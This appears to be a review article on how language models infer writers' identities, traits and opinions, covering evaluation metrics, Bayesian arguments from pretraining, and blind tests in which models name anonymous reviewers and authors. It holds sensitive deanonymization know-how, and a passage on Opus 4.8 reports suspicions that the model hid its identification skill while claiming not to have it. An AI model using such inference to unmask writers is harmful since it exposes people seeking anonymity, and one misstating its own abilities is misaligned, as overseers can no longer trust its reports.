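# How well language models infer individual minds from writing, and the alignment risks that follow

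## What can be inferred about a writer, and how success is measured

Author inference means working out something about a person from what that person has written. Human readers do it without much thought, scholars have done it with statistics since the late nineteenth century, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it on request. Take an invented message:

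> Sorry for the slow reply, I was on nights all week and the little one has chickenpox. The new rota is a joke, they'd never try it on the consultants. Whilst I'm moaning, did you ever finish that Le Guin?

A British reader would quickly infer from "rota", "whilst" and "consultants" (meaning senior doctors) that the writer works shifts at a hospital in Britain or Ireland and is not a consultant. The writer has a small child at home, so is probably between 25 and 45. Other guesses are less certain. The grumbling could come from someone prone to low moods, or from a bad week. The remark about consultants suggests a view on fairness at work, which a reader might use to predict the writer's answer to a new question, such as whether hospital staff should have the right to strike. A stranger would have no idea who the writer is, though a friend would know at once.

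A reader can try to name the writer, or to estimate facts about them, their personality, their beliefs or their future answers. Skill at one of these tasks implies little about skill at the others. For example, a friend who can name the writer may be wrong about their views on strikes, while a pollster who knows only the writer's occupation may predict those views correctly without being able to identify the writer.

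Researchers therefore test these tasks separately. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines authorship attribution as finding the most likely author of a text among a set of candidates, authorship verification as deciding whether a given person wrote it, and author profiling as inferring attributes of the writer. Attribution can also be open, with no list of candidates, so a random guess has almost no chance of being right. Deanonymization means linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text or account to a real person, or to another account of the same person.

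For personality, most studies use the Big Five, which describes people from low to high on five broad traits. Extraversion covers sociability and assertiveness, agreeableness covers consideration for others, and conscientiousness covers order and reliability. Neuroticism is the tendency to feel anxiety and sadness, and openness covers imagination and interest in ideas. Psychologists measure the traits by asking people how well short phrases describe them. Phrases in the original Big Five Inventory include "Is outgoing, sociable" and "Is a reliable worker" (Soto and John, *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*). To test a language model, researchers usually have it score a person's writing or speech on the five traits, then compare those scores with the person's questionnaire results. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) did this with spoken and written streams of thought and with video diaries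 in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*.

### Habits, topics and memory

The oldest statistical tool is stylometry, the measurement of writing habits. Zhang and Zhang list typical features: average word length, average sentence length, the ratio of distinct words to all words, the number of punctuation marks, and the number of function words such as "the" and "is". Function words are useful because they carry little content, so how often a writer uses them depends less on the topic.

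An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Computers can compare these lists very fast, which makes it practical to search large collections. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) turned about 89,000 profiles from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, into embeddings and kept the 100 nearest to each target for a language model to read. Embeddings follow topic more than style, and Zhang and Zhang found them of little use for comparing news writers.

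A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they run it over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and keep adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A good guess about the writer makes the next word easier to predict, so a model can learn to infer things about writers during this stage. In post-training, developers adjust the weights further, using example conversations and ratings of answers, until the program works as an assistant. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall after training without a web search or supplied documents.

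Parametric knowledge, which a model acquires in training, complicates any claim that the model has "read" someone, because the model can reach a right answer with or without it. The model can infer from evidence in the text that a nurse who mentions "rota" and "consultants" works in a British hospital, even if the nurse has never published anything. But if pretraining included thousands of posts by the same nurse, the model may produce the nurse's name because the new message resembles those posts, without inferring anything about the nurse's character.

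Models appear to be able to name a writer only if they already know of them. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access, candidates or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. Separately, they gave each model only the writer's name or username and asked how familiar it was. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, and of under 2% of texts by people it rated as unknown.

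The two routes sometimes mix. In one of their cases, Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of a scientific manuscript from the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's reading of the debate over economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with faintly non-native syntax. Interpreting these clues takes only ordinary inference, but getting from them to a name requires knowing who works in the field. That knowledge is usually not enough by itself. When Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only topic keywords for 34 recent papers and asked for researchers who work on the problem, it named a co-author for 12% of the papers. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote it, the figure was 76%. The full text adds content as well as style, so the gap does not measure the effect of style alone.

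A high score for naming authors is thus poor evidence that a model can judge a stranger. Personality studies mostly avoid this problem because their participants are private people whose answers the researchers collected themselves.

### Counting right names

A program that identifies people from their writing can name the wrong person or miss someone it could have found. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right, not counting cases where it declines to guess. Recall is the share of findable people it correctly identifies.

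Lermen and colleagues had an automated agent with web search try to identify 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model first removed names and links. The agent offered 251 names, of which 226 were right, and abstained on nearly all the rest. Its precision was 226 out of 251, or 90%, and its recall was 226 out of 338, or 67%. A program that answers only when it is very sure makes fewer mistakes but finds fewer people, which raises precision and lowers recall. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%. Some combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either is low.

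Neither number means much without the base rate, which is how common something is before considering any evidence about the individual. Suppose a matching program is run on 1,000 people. It finds 60% of those who have a second account in its database, names no account for the other 40%, and wrongly names an account for 5% of those who have none.

| People with a second account | Right matches | False matches | Precision |
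|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| 10 | 6 | about 50 | 11% |

The program is the same in every row. In most of their experiments, Lermen and colleagues assume that every target has a match to find, which they call a best case. They vary this assumption in a separate analysis. They also argue that the rate of false guesses should carry over from their test profiles to real ones. That seems plausible, but precision would carry over only if the share of targets who have a match were also about the same.

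### The guess that fits everybody

Most British nurses are women, so a program that reads the message above and answers "nurse, so probably a woman" will often be right without having learned anything about this writer beyond the job. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) had a model infer the age bracket, gender and country of people who donated their ChatGPT histories, and checked its answers against a survey. In one group of 212 Indian donors, 174 were men. Answering "man" every time would be right for 82% of that group but would identify none of the women. Zaman and Garimella therefore compare their model with a rule that always picks the most common category, and examine its errors group by group. In their full sample, the model beat that rule on gender but still misclassified half the women as men.

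Predictions of opinions need the same check. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had language models answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, on behalf of 1,052 real people. Random guessing would get 35% right, and giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question would get 59.3%. A model given each person's age, gender, race and similar facts got 60.4%. That is only about one point better than ignoring individual differences, so reporting the 60.4% alone could make the model seem to know more about individuals than it did.

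*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits any person's answer to a question into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from that mean. If average support for hospital strikes is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the nurse answers 85, her deviation is +25. Predicting the 60 requires knowledge of people in general, while predicting the +25 requires knowledge of the nurse. When most deviations are small, a method that predicts the item mean for everyone will have a small average error, and we can't tell from that error alone that the method treats everyone alike.

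A high correlation can also hide a failure to tell people apart. A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Its square is the share of variance they have in common, so an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to 25% and an *r* of 0.2 to only 4%. A survey might ask about strikes, where the average answer is 60, and about whether theft from a friend is wrong, where the average is 97. Predicting 60 and 97 for every participant will probably give a high correlation across questions, because people tend to answer the second question higher than the first. Testing whether a method tells people apart requires computing the correlation across people, separately for each question, which few studies do. Of 52 empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions,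 and none of the six reported how well predicting each question's average would have done.

Even a genuine correlation across people leaves room for bad predictions. If three people score 2, 3 and 4 on a trait and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet every prediction is off by a point. A stricter measure, *R*², takes the predictions as they stand:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (sum of squared errors from giving everyone the average)

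Here the model's squared errors add up to 3. Guessing the average of 3 for everyone gives squared errors of 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 2. *R*² is therefore 1 − 3/2, or −0.5, and a negative value means that the average was the better guess. Yang and Li (2026) found a negative *R*² with real data in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, when they had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score agreeableness from transcripts of speech. The scores correlated weakly with a questionnaire (*r* = 0.175), but *R*² was −0.39. Much of the error came from people who described themselves as quite disagreeable. They averaged 2.4 on a nine-point scale, but the model gave them an average score of 6.8.

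### Where the right answers come from

Each of these measures needs a right answer to score against, called ground truth. For naming and matching, the ground truth is who wrote each text. It is hard to find texts whose author the researchers know but the model could not have memorized. Desai and colleagues used 15,136 peer reviews from ICML, a machine learning conference, whose reviewers' identities had never become public, along with texts that appeared after most of the tested models came out. Lermen and colleagues used people who had linked their own accounts, and also split single users' histories in two and tried to match the halves.

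Tests of identification rely on people whose identities can be checked, and these people differ from those who are hiding. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that someone who posts a LinkedIn address may never have cared about anonymity, and that two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one. These tests therefore probably overstate recall for the people with the most to lose from being identified. The credited author also may not have written the text. Desai and colleagues ran 1,559 published peer reviews through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which flagged 770 of them. Models named the credited reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews. Excluding those reviews nearly doubles Opus 5.5's accuracy on the published set, from 15% to 28%.

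For facts, personality and beliefs, researchers usually establish the ground truth by asking the person. Self-report is fairly safe for age or country, but a personality questionnaire records how people describe themselves, which isn't the same as how they are. Some people agree with almost any statement. Soto and John balance phrases that indicate a high level of a trait against phrases that indicate a low one, so that indiscriminate agreement cancels out. Psychologists have also long worried that people flatter themselves. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis covering 33,033 people, compared self-ratings with ratings of the same people by others and found almost no difference between the averages. That counts against general self-flattery, but it doesn't show how accurate any one person is, since people who overrate themselves and people who underrate themselves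 can offset each other in an average.

The setting can also distort the evidence. Yang and Li recruited their participants at workplace training sessions, where it helps to sound calm and cooperative, and they warn that this may have weakened signs of less desirable traits. Even without this distortion, a model can't be expected to agree fully with a questionnaire. Wright and colleagues use a more realistic benchmark, the agreement between people's ratings of themselves and other people's ratings of them.

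Studies that predict a person's answers hold some of those answers back and score the model on them. Park and colleagues removed the target questions from what the model received, and dropped questions that overlapped too closely with the interviews. When the same participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 79.5% of the time, a figure known as test-retest consistency. Predicting the most common answer for everyone is correct 59.3% of the time, so using information about individuals can improve accuracy by about 20 percentage points before it reaches the participants' own consistency.

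Ahn and colleagues used repeated answers, given about four weeks apart, to split each deviation into a stable part and noise. The stable part made up 61% of the variance, which is the most any predictor could explain if the noise is unpredictable. A person's own earlier answer explains less because it also contains noise. If 61% of the variance is stable, two rounds of answers correlate at about 0.61, so one round explains only about 37% of the variance in the other. People's consistency with themselves is still a demanding standard, but a method that predicted the stable part perfectly would exceed it.

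Repeated answers don't show whether someone made a slip or changed their mind. If a nurse turns against strikes between the two surveys, her new answer is counted as noise. Answers also look more stable when people remember which box they ticked last time, and someone who gives the same untrue answer twice counts as perfectly consistent.

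## Why predicting text leads a model to guess at its writer

During pretraining, a language model learns to give more probability to the word that actually comes next. People with different jobs, beliefs and habits choose different words, so the words someone has already written are evidence about who is writing, and therefore about the next word. A model that uses this evidence will predict better than one that doesn't, so training favors inferring the writer, even though the model isn't directly trained to identify authors and most training text doesn't describe them.

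Suppose the nurse's message breaks off after "The new rota is a joke, they'd never try it on the". A hospital worker could easily continue with "consultants". A warehouse worker on nights would more likely write "managers" or "day shift". Probability theory has a rule for combining such possibilities:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(next word | author, text)

The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over every possible author. P(author | text) is the probability that a particular candidate is the writer, given the words so far. P(next word | author, text) is the probability that this candidate would choose the word next. Suppose the message suggests a 70% chance that the writer is a hospital worker and a 30% chance that they are a warehouse worker. If a hospital worker would write "consultants" next 20% of the time and a warehouse worker 0.1% of the time, the word's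 probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.001, or about 14%. A predictor that had learned nothing about the writer from the message, and put the chance of a hospital worker at 5%, would give the word a probability of about 1%.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with a hidden author state that includes emotions, beliefs and goals. The candidates therefore needn't be named people, and a nurse after a bad week is a different candidate from the same nurse on holiday. By Bayes' rule, each candidate's probability is proportional to how common such writers are, multiplied by how likely they would be to produce the text so far.

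All this describes an ideal predictor. A real network might approximate the right probabilities without containing anything like a guess about the author, and only experiments can show whether it contains one.

### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a very small experiment of this kind. It uses an imaginary encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. Type A believes one list of statements, type B believes a different list, and type O believes everything on both, including the contradictions. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles without author labels and trained a small neural network to predict them.

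We can use the formula to calculate how much inferring the author's type would improve the network's predictions, assuming the two lists are equally long and share no statements. One statement from list A rules out a type B author and makes type A twice as likely as type O, because type O draws from list A only half the time. The next statement therefore comes from list A with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. A predictor that ignored authorship would keep this probability at 1/2 throughout the article.

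Researchers often score predictions in bits. The penalty is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened, so it is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and 3 bits for 1/8. Over an article by a type A author, a predictor that ignores authorship incurs 10 bits of penalty for predicting which list each statement comes from. One that follows the formula incurs about 1.6 bits, mostly on the first statement.

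The trained network did infer the author's type. A simple classifier recovered the type 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token (the unit of text that a model reads, here presumably one statement). That is about the best possible accuracy. On the assumptions above, even an ideal guesser would misclassify 1 article in 48, because type O authors sometimes happen to draw all five statements from one list. The network also used the information. When Andreas set its internal state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A text 89% of the time.

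A predictor could also commit to its best guess about the author instead of averaging over candidates. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes both possibilities for language models, with hidden "concepts" in place of authors. In the encyclopedia, committing early makes predictions worse. After a single statement from list A, the best guess is type A. A predictor that commits to that guess will rule out list B, which type A authors never use, but the next statement will come from list B one time in six.

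Andreas describes real writers using the belief-desire-intention model from philosophy, in which a person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to words. A language model gets only the words, but it can better continue an argument that rutabagas are sentient if it works out what else someone with that opinion would believe, even though the opinion is false and rare in the training data. Andreas claims only that models of the time sometimes formed partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. In one example, a network was trained on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings, and a single neuron indicated with 92% accuracy whether a reviewer's rating was good or bad.

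### Truesight

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, uses "truesight" to mean a model's ability to work out who wrote a text. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (Gwern, 2025) extends the term to inferring any hidden fact about how a text came about. These facts include the author's age, sex and nationality, as well as the situation, such as whether a prompt comes from a developer running a safety test.

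Janus is also one source of the broader hypothesis that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their training text. Janus calls the model a "simulator" and the characters it produces "simulacra". The model relates to these characters somewhat as the laws of physics relate to the objects they govern, so a belief or goal in the output belongs to the character, and the same model can produce another character with the opposite belief. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which reviews this hypothesis, defines a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, so predicting their words requires both the persona and the situation.

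*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reasoning to any hidden property that runs through a document. Topic and genre are such properties, as is the author, and inferring them may improve a model's predictions more than inferring the author does.

Soni, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Pre-trained Human Language Models*, tested models about the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, on held-out social media posts. GPT-2 itself had a perplexity of 115. A version trained further on social media reached 36, and one that also used the same person's earlier posts reached 28. Adapting to the genre therefore reduced the model's uncertainty by about 1.7 bits per token, and adding the individual's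 history reduced it by a further 0.37. Some of the second reduction probably comes from people returning to the same subjects, which a model can predict without any insight into their character.

### How many bits it takes to find someone

Bits can also measure how far a text narrows down who wrote it. Each bit halves the number of possible authors, so singling out one of 8 billion people takes about 33 bits (2³³ is about 8.6 billion). Singling out one of the 89,000 Hacker News accounts that Lermen and colleagues searched takes about 16.4 bits.

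Suppose a writer has ten unusual habits, such as a favorite phrase or a way of using dashes, and each is three times as common in this writer's texts as in other people's. Finding one of these habits in a text provides log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of evidence that this person wrote it. If the habits are independent, finding all ten provides 15.8 bits and favors the writer by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Among 89,000 equally likely accounts, the writer's would then have a probability of about 40%. Reaching 99% would take about 23 bits, or fifteen such habits. Among 8 billion people, ten habits would give the writer a probability of about 1 in 135,000.

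Real habits are not independent, because they have common causes. "Whilst", "rota" and "consultants" all follow from working in a British hospital, so after the first appears, the others are much less surprising. In an extreme case, a third of other people have all ten habits and the rest have none. Each habit is still three times as common in the writer as in others, but all ten give only as much information as one, 1.58 bits instead of the 15.8 they would give if they were independent. Dependence can also help a search when two traits rarely occur together. British spelling and detailed knowledge of American high school football may each be fairly common, but so few people have both that the combination rules out more people than it would if the two were independent.

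Identifying a person takes far less information than describing them. A passport number, for example, identifies its holder in a few digits but doesn't help predict what they will write. People's earlier posts improved the predictions of Soni and colleagues' model by 0.37 bits per token. Over 1,000 tokens, that comes to about 370 bits, more than ten times what it takes to pick out one person on Earth.

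### What good prediction leaves out

If two people would write the same text with the same probability, the text can't help anyone tell them apart. Almost anyone could write "Thanks, see you Monday." More text usually helps, but only with differences that affect the writing. Two nurses who never mention strikes may hold opposite views on them, and a model could predict every message from both without representing either view. Andreas gives this problem, which statisticians call unidentifiability, as one reason training may settle on the wrong hidden variables.

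People also adapt their writing to their audience. The nurse who calls the rota a joke to a friend might tell a manager that it "presents some challenges". In the belief-desire-intention model, desires shape the words as much as beliefs do, so inferring a belief requires guessing what the writer wanted from the reader. A language model can predict the polite version very well by recognizing a message to a manager. Andreas says the belief-desire-intention model is itself too simple, since people sometimes write with no particular intention and some text comes from automated programs.

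A stereotype may give a model most of the predictive benefit available. Once the model has inferred that the writer is an annoyed British nurse, knowing this particular nurse might improve its predictions of only a few words. Gwern guesses that age, sex, location and name would account for most of the gain from truesight, with tens of thousands of subtler attributes sharing the rest. Gwern proposes testing this by forcing a model's internal representation of the author to match the wrong person and measuring how much worse its predictions get, but reports no results.

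A small benefit per word can still shape a model, because pretraining repeats it over an enormous amount of text. But predicting a person's words better may do little to help infer the things we'd most like to know about them. Soni and colleagues also had their models classify people's stances on five topics, including abortion and climate change, from tweets. Access to the person's earlier tweets, where available, raised the score only from 68.6 to 71.1 out of 100, a difference that was not statistically significant.

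Kang and colleagues describe a related problem with simulating people from a short list of traits. Such a list fits many people, so two runs from the same list can produce people who disagree about everything else. The researchers don't consider this the model's mistake, because the list never specified one person.

### From base model to chatbot

The predictive argument applies most directly to a base model, which has only been pretrained. Post-training rewards other things, such as helpfulness and a consistent voice. Kang and colleagues argue that it makes the personality behind the model's own words nearly independent of the preceding text.

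One study compared base and post-trained versions of seven open models by having them write the human side of conversations. In one set of dialogues about planning a trip, human participants mentioned an average of 0.9 of their assigned preferences per turn, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 for base models and 2.8 to 6.6 for post-trained models. When the other speaker opened by asking how they were, the human and a base model said they were fine, while a post-trained model went straight to asking for outdoor seating. These results measure how well a model writes as someone else, so they don't show that post-training stops it from inferring things about the person whose writing it reads. The models that named so many writers for Desai and colleagues in 2026 had all been through post-training.

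An early measurement on GPT-4's base model shows that its next-word probabilities can contain information about who wrote a text. Janus gave the model two comments from the same online discussion, one by Gwern and one by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, each followed by the words "comment by". The model assigned a probability of about 92% to Gwern's name after Gwern's comment, and about 6% to "Beth" after Barnes's.

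Barnes's comment was stronger evidence of its author than Gwern's. It made "Beth" about 1,100 times as likely as it was after Gwern's comment, a gain of 10.1 bits, while Gwern's comment made "Gwern" 35 times as likely as it was after Barnes's, a gain of 5.1 bits. "Gwern" still ended up with the higher probability because it started higher. Gwern has written a great deal about language models, and the model gave that name more than 2% even after Barnes's comment, while "Beth" started from 0.005%. A weaker base model, davinci-002, gave the right names only 1.3% and 0.01%, though each comment still shifted the odds toward its real author by about 2 bits. Two comments can't establish an accuracy rate, and Gwern was easy to identify.

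Users who tried the same comments on the chat version of GPT-4 got mixed results. Sometimes it listed famous machine learning researchers who write nothing like Gwern. But when one user kept janus's wording, it named Gwern ten times out of ten. The chat version could therefore still make the inference, but whether it gave the name depended on how the user asked.

The online essay *Truesight* suggests that models may refuse to speculate about people because post-training teaches them that announcing such guesses is rude. A model that refuses may still have inferred something about the writer. The essay recommends making the model choose from fixed options, or reading the probabilities it gives to each. Researchers can also train probes, simple classifiers like the one Andreas used, to look for the inference in a model's internal activity.

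## Blind tests of naming the author of a single text

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays, now called the Federalist Papers, in support of the proposed American Constitution. They signed them all "Publius", and Hamilton and Madison each later claimed to have written the same twelve. In *Inference and Disputed Authorship: The Federalist* (1964), Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted function words to work out who wrote the disputed essays. They couldn't tell the two men apart by their arguments or sentence length, because both were making the same case and both averaged between 34 and 35 words a sentence.

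In their known writing, Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in five thousand. A 2,000-word essay should contain about six uses if Hamilton wrote it and probably none if Madison did. If each use is independent of the others, the chance of finding no "upon" is about 0.25% for Hamilton and 67% for Madison, so its absence favors Madison by about 270 to 1, or 8 bits. Words tend to cluster in real prose, so Mosteller and Wallace used a formula that allows for clustering and gives more cautious odds. They then combined the evidence from 30 words and attributed all twelve essays to Madison.

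Eight bits is more than enough to pick an author from two candidates, but picking one from 100,000 takes 16.6 bits. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tested that many in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (2012). They described 100,000 blogs by over a thousand features, such as the frequencies of function words and punctuation marks, then set aside a few posts from one blog and had a program pick the blog they came from. Its first guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with 0.001% for a random guess. When the program could abstain if unsure, more than 80% of the answers it gave were right, but it gave only about half as many right answers.

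Later researchers trained networks to learn the features instead of choosing them by hand. Rivera-Soto and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give nearby embeddings to texts by the same person, so that it could compare writers who were not in its training data. Such a network can do well in training by recognizing topics rather than style, since people often write about the same subjects. Wegmann and colleagues (2022) therefore trained on harder comparisons, in which texts by different people shared a topic.

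Language models offer another approach, because a model that has learned one person's habits should predict that person's words best. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate small model from scratch for each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others, and the method confirmed that Ruth Plumly Thompson wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book, first published under L. Frank Baum's name. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities that an existing model gives to a text instead of training new models. With large enough models, this matched or beat the learned embeddings in most settings.

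Asking a chatbot worked less well at first. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) showed models pairs of *Guardian* articles and asked whether the same person wrote both. Pairs by the same writer covered different topics, and pairs by different writers shared a topic, so matching by topic would give wrong answers. With equal numbers of each kind, GPT-4 Turbo found 51% of the same-author pairs at 74% precision. When only a quarter of the pairs had the same author, its precision fell to 46%. Another model, Baichuan2, found 97% of the same-author pairs in the balanced test by calling almost everything a match.

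All these methods need writing samples to compare, but a large language model may already have been trained on the candidates' work, so it can try to name the author from the text alone. Two separate 2025 studies, one by Hicke and Mimno and one by Adewumi and colleagues, found that models could do this for famous authors but struggled with less popular ones.

### A draft of 125 words

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian political comedy into Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and asked who the author was. It named her, although she had turned off the chatbot's memory. She got the same answer through the API, the interface for developers, and so did a friend on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different political writer. Piper described the test in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*,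 published by the online magazine The Argument.

The opening of a political column considerably narrows the list of likely authors, so Piper also tested writing unlike her usual work. Opus 4.7 also named her from a progress report on a student's essays about Pokémon, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had attributed the film review to someone else.

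The model failed on friends of Piper's who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed two other members, one of whom was Piper. She suspects that friends pick up each other's verbal habits. A reader suggested in the comments that a model may favor Piper's name whenever someone sets this puzzle, because she is known for setting it. Either idea could explain why the model named Piper for a friend's messages, but the reader's can't explain why the same model named other people correctly.

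In *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens), Opus 4.7 reliably named Patrick Stevens, a self-described minor internet writer, from a newly written account of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which Stevens had published perhaps three passing comments. The prompt gave a hint, that the writer had published work and that other copies of Claude had made the identification, but the hint alone didn't produce the name. Identifying Megan McArdle, a *Washington Post* columnist whom FlowingData quotes, took 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of the eulogy she gave for her mother, with some biographical details removed.

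Other attempts were less successful. One user counted four successes and four failures, and thought the successes depended on familiar topics. A reader who tested Piper's essay kept getting wrong names at first, then noticed that most of them came from a list of favorite writers in their account settings. After the reader deleted the list, Opus 4.7 repeatedly named Piper. Account information can also produce false successes. In an early run by Desai and colleagues, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written.

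Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, did worse. Users reported that it often declined and insisted that it had no such ability. One person, whom Opus 4.7 had reliably identified, got no correct answers from Opus 4.8 with nearly the same prompts. Opus 4.8 named another person from a forthcoming post, but with a different text it offered guesses only after four rounds of persuasion, and the first twenty names were all wrong. Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide the skill, while others pointed out that it had also done worse on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model that says it doesn't know is hiding the skill or lacks it. Desai and colleagues later found that the same model declined far more often through Claude Code than through the API.

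### Testing 18,677 texts

People who try this informally mostly have a lot of writing online, and they are more likely to tell others when it works. Desai and colleagues ran the test in November 2026 on 18,677 texts of six kinds. They gave five models one text at a time, with no search, tools or list of candidates, and asked for the author's name, the observations supporting it and a level of confidence.

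Two of the six sets were private. One held the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the ICML machine learning conference in 2020. Hal Daumé III, a co-author who had been a program chair of the conference, ran those tests alone so that no one else on the team saw the reviews. The other private set held 398 reviews that six researchers, four of them co-authors, contributed. The public sets were journal reviews, papers on language processing, short stories and novel excerpts, and Reddit comments of at least 200 words, all posted after Opus 5.5 came out on September 22.

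| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Contributed reviews | 398 | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Papers (any co-author) | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories | 206 | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments (username) | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
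| Journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

The ICML result is the most striking because no model could have memorized the answers. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of the reviews, so always naming the same typical reviewer would be right about 0.03% of the time. Fable 5.2 was right 55% of the time, or 50% if the name had to match exactly. Still, a review of a machine learning paper reveals its writer's profession, so the model is in effect choosing among some thousands of researchers, many of whom publish often. The models also had the benefit of hindsight, since a student who reviewed in 2020 may have published a great deal by 2026. The same review might have been much harder to attribute when it was written.

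The AI-written reviews mentioned earlier make journal reviews look harder to attribute than they are. Without them, Fable 5.2 reached 39%, and it reached 78% on reviews for the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent.

On Reddit the right answer was a username, so a correct guess links a comment to an account but doesn't reveal a legal name. Fable 5.2's accuracy depended heavily on how much the account had posted in the same forum over a year. It identified the author of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments, 13% for users with 1 to 50, and 2% (one of 47) for users with none. Accuracy also varied by forum, from 79% in one for C++ programmers to 13% in one for anthropology questions. Prolific users supplied more of the comments, so the overall accuracy of 31% overstates the risk to a typical member of the sample. Fable 5.2 identified 26% of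 the 860 users at least once.

Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words. However, each group had only about 30 stories, and the longer ones may have come from better-known writers. The author's popularity made a much larger difference. Fable 5.2 named every author whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, half of those with 1,000 to 10,000, and 4% of those with no profile there.

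Fable 5.2, released less than two months after Opus 5.5, scored higher on every set. Some of that gap may reflect the settings, because Desai and colleagues ran each model at its default reasoning effort, which was high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Opus 5.5.

### How far to trust a confident answer

On the public texts, Fable 5.2 averaged 17% confidence and was right 27% of the time, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek's model averaged 43% confidence and was right 5% of the time.

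Fable 5.2's confidence separated good guesses from bad ones. Only 0.3% of its answers gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence. A quarter of its answers had a confidence of 25% or more, and 87% of those were right, compared with 27% of all its answers. Someone who ignored every answer below that level would still keep about four-fifths of the right names. Narayanan's program lost half of its right answers for a similar improvement in precision. The two tests used very different writers, so these results don't rank the methods, but they do show that a model's low overall accuracy does little to protect the people it recognizes.

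Asking the model more than once also helps show which answers are likely to be right. Desai and colleagues put the Reddit comments to Fable 5.2 five times. Its accuracy stayed between 30% and 31%, but only about a third of the comments (404) got the same answer every time. Of those, 310 (77%) were right and 94 got the same wrong username in all five runs. Most of the remaining comments got wrong names that changed between runs. Agreement between runs is therefore a useful sign that an answer is right, but a weaker one than it may seem.

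### What makes a writer recognizable

Reddit activity and Goodreads ratings are rough measures of how much writing by or about a person a model may have seen in training. Developers of the leading models don't release their training data, so Desai and colleagues relied on the models' own familiarity ratings, from 0 to 3.

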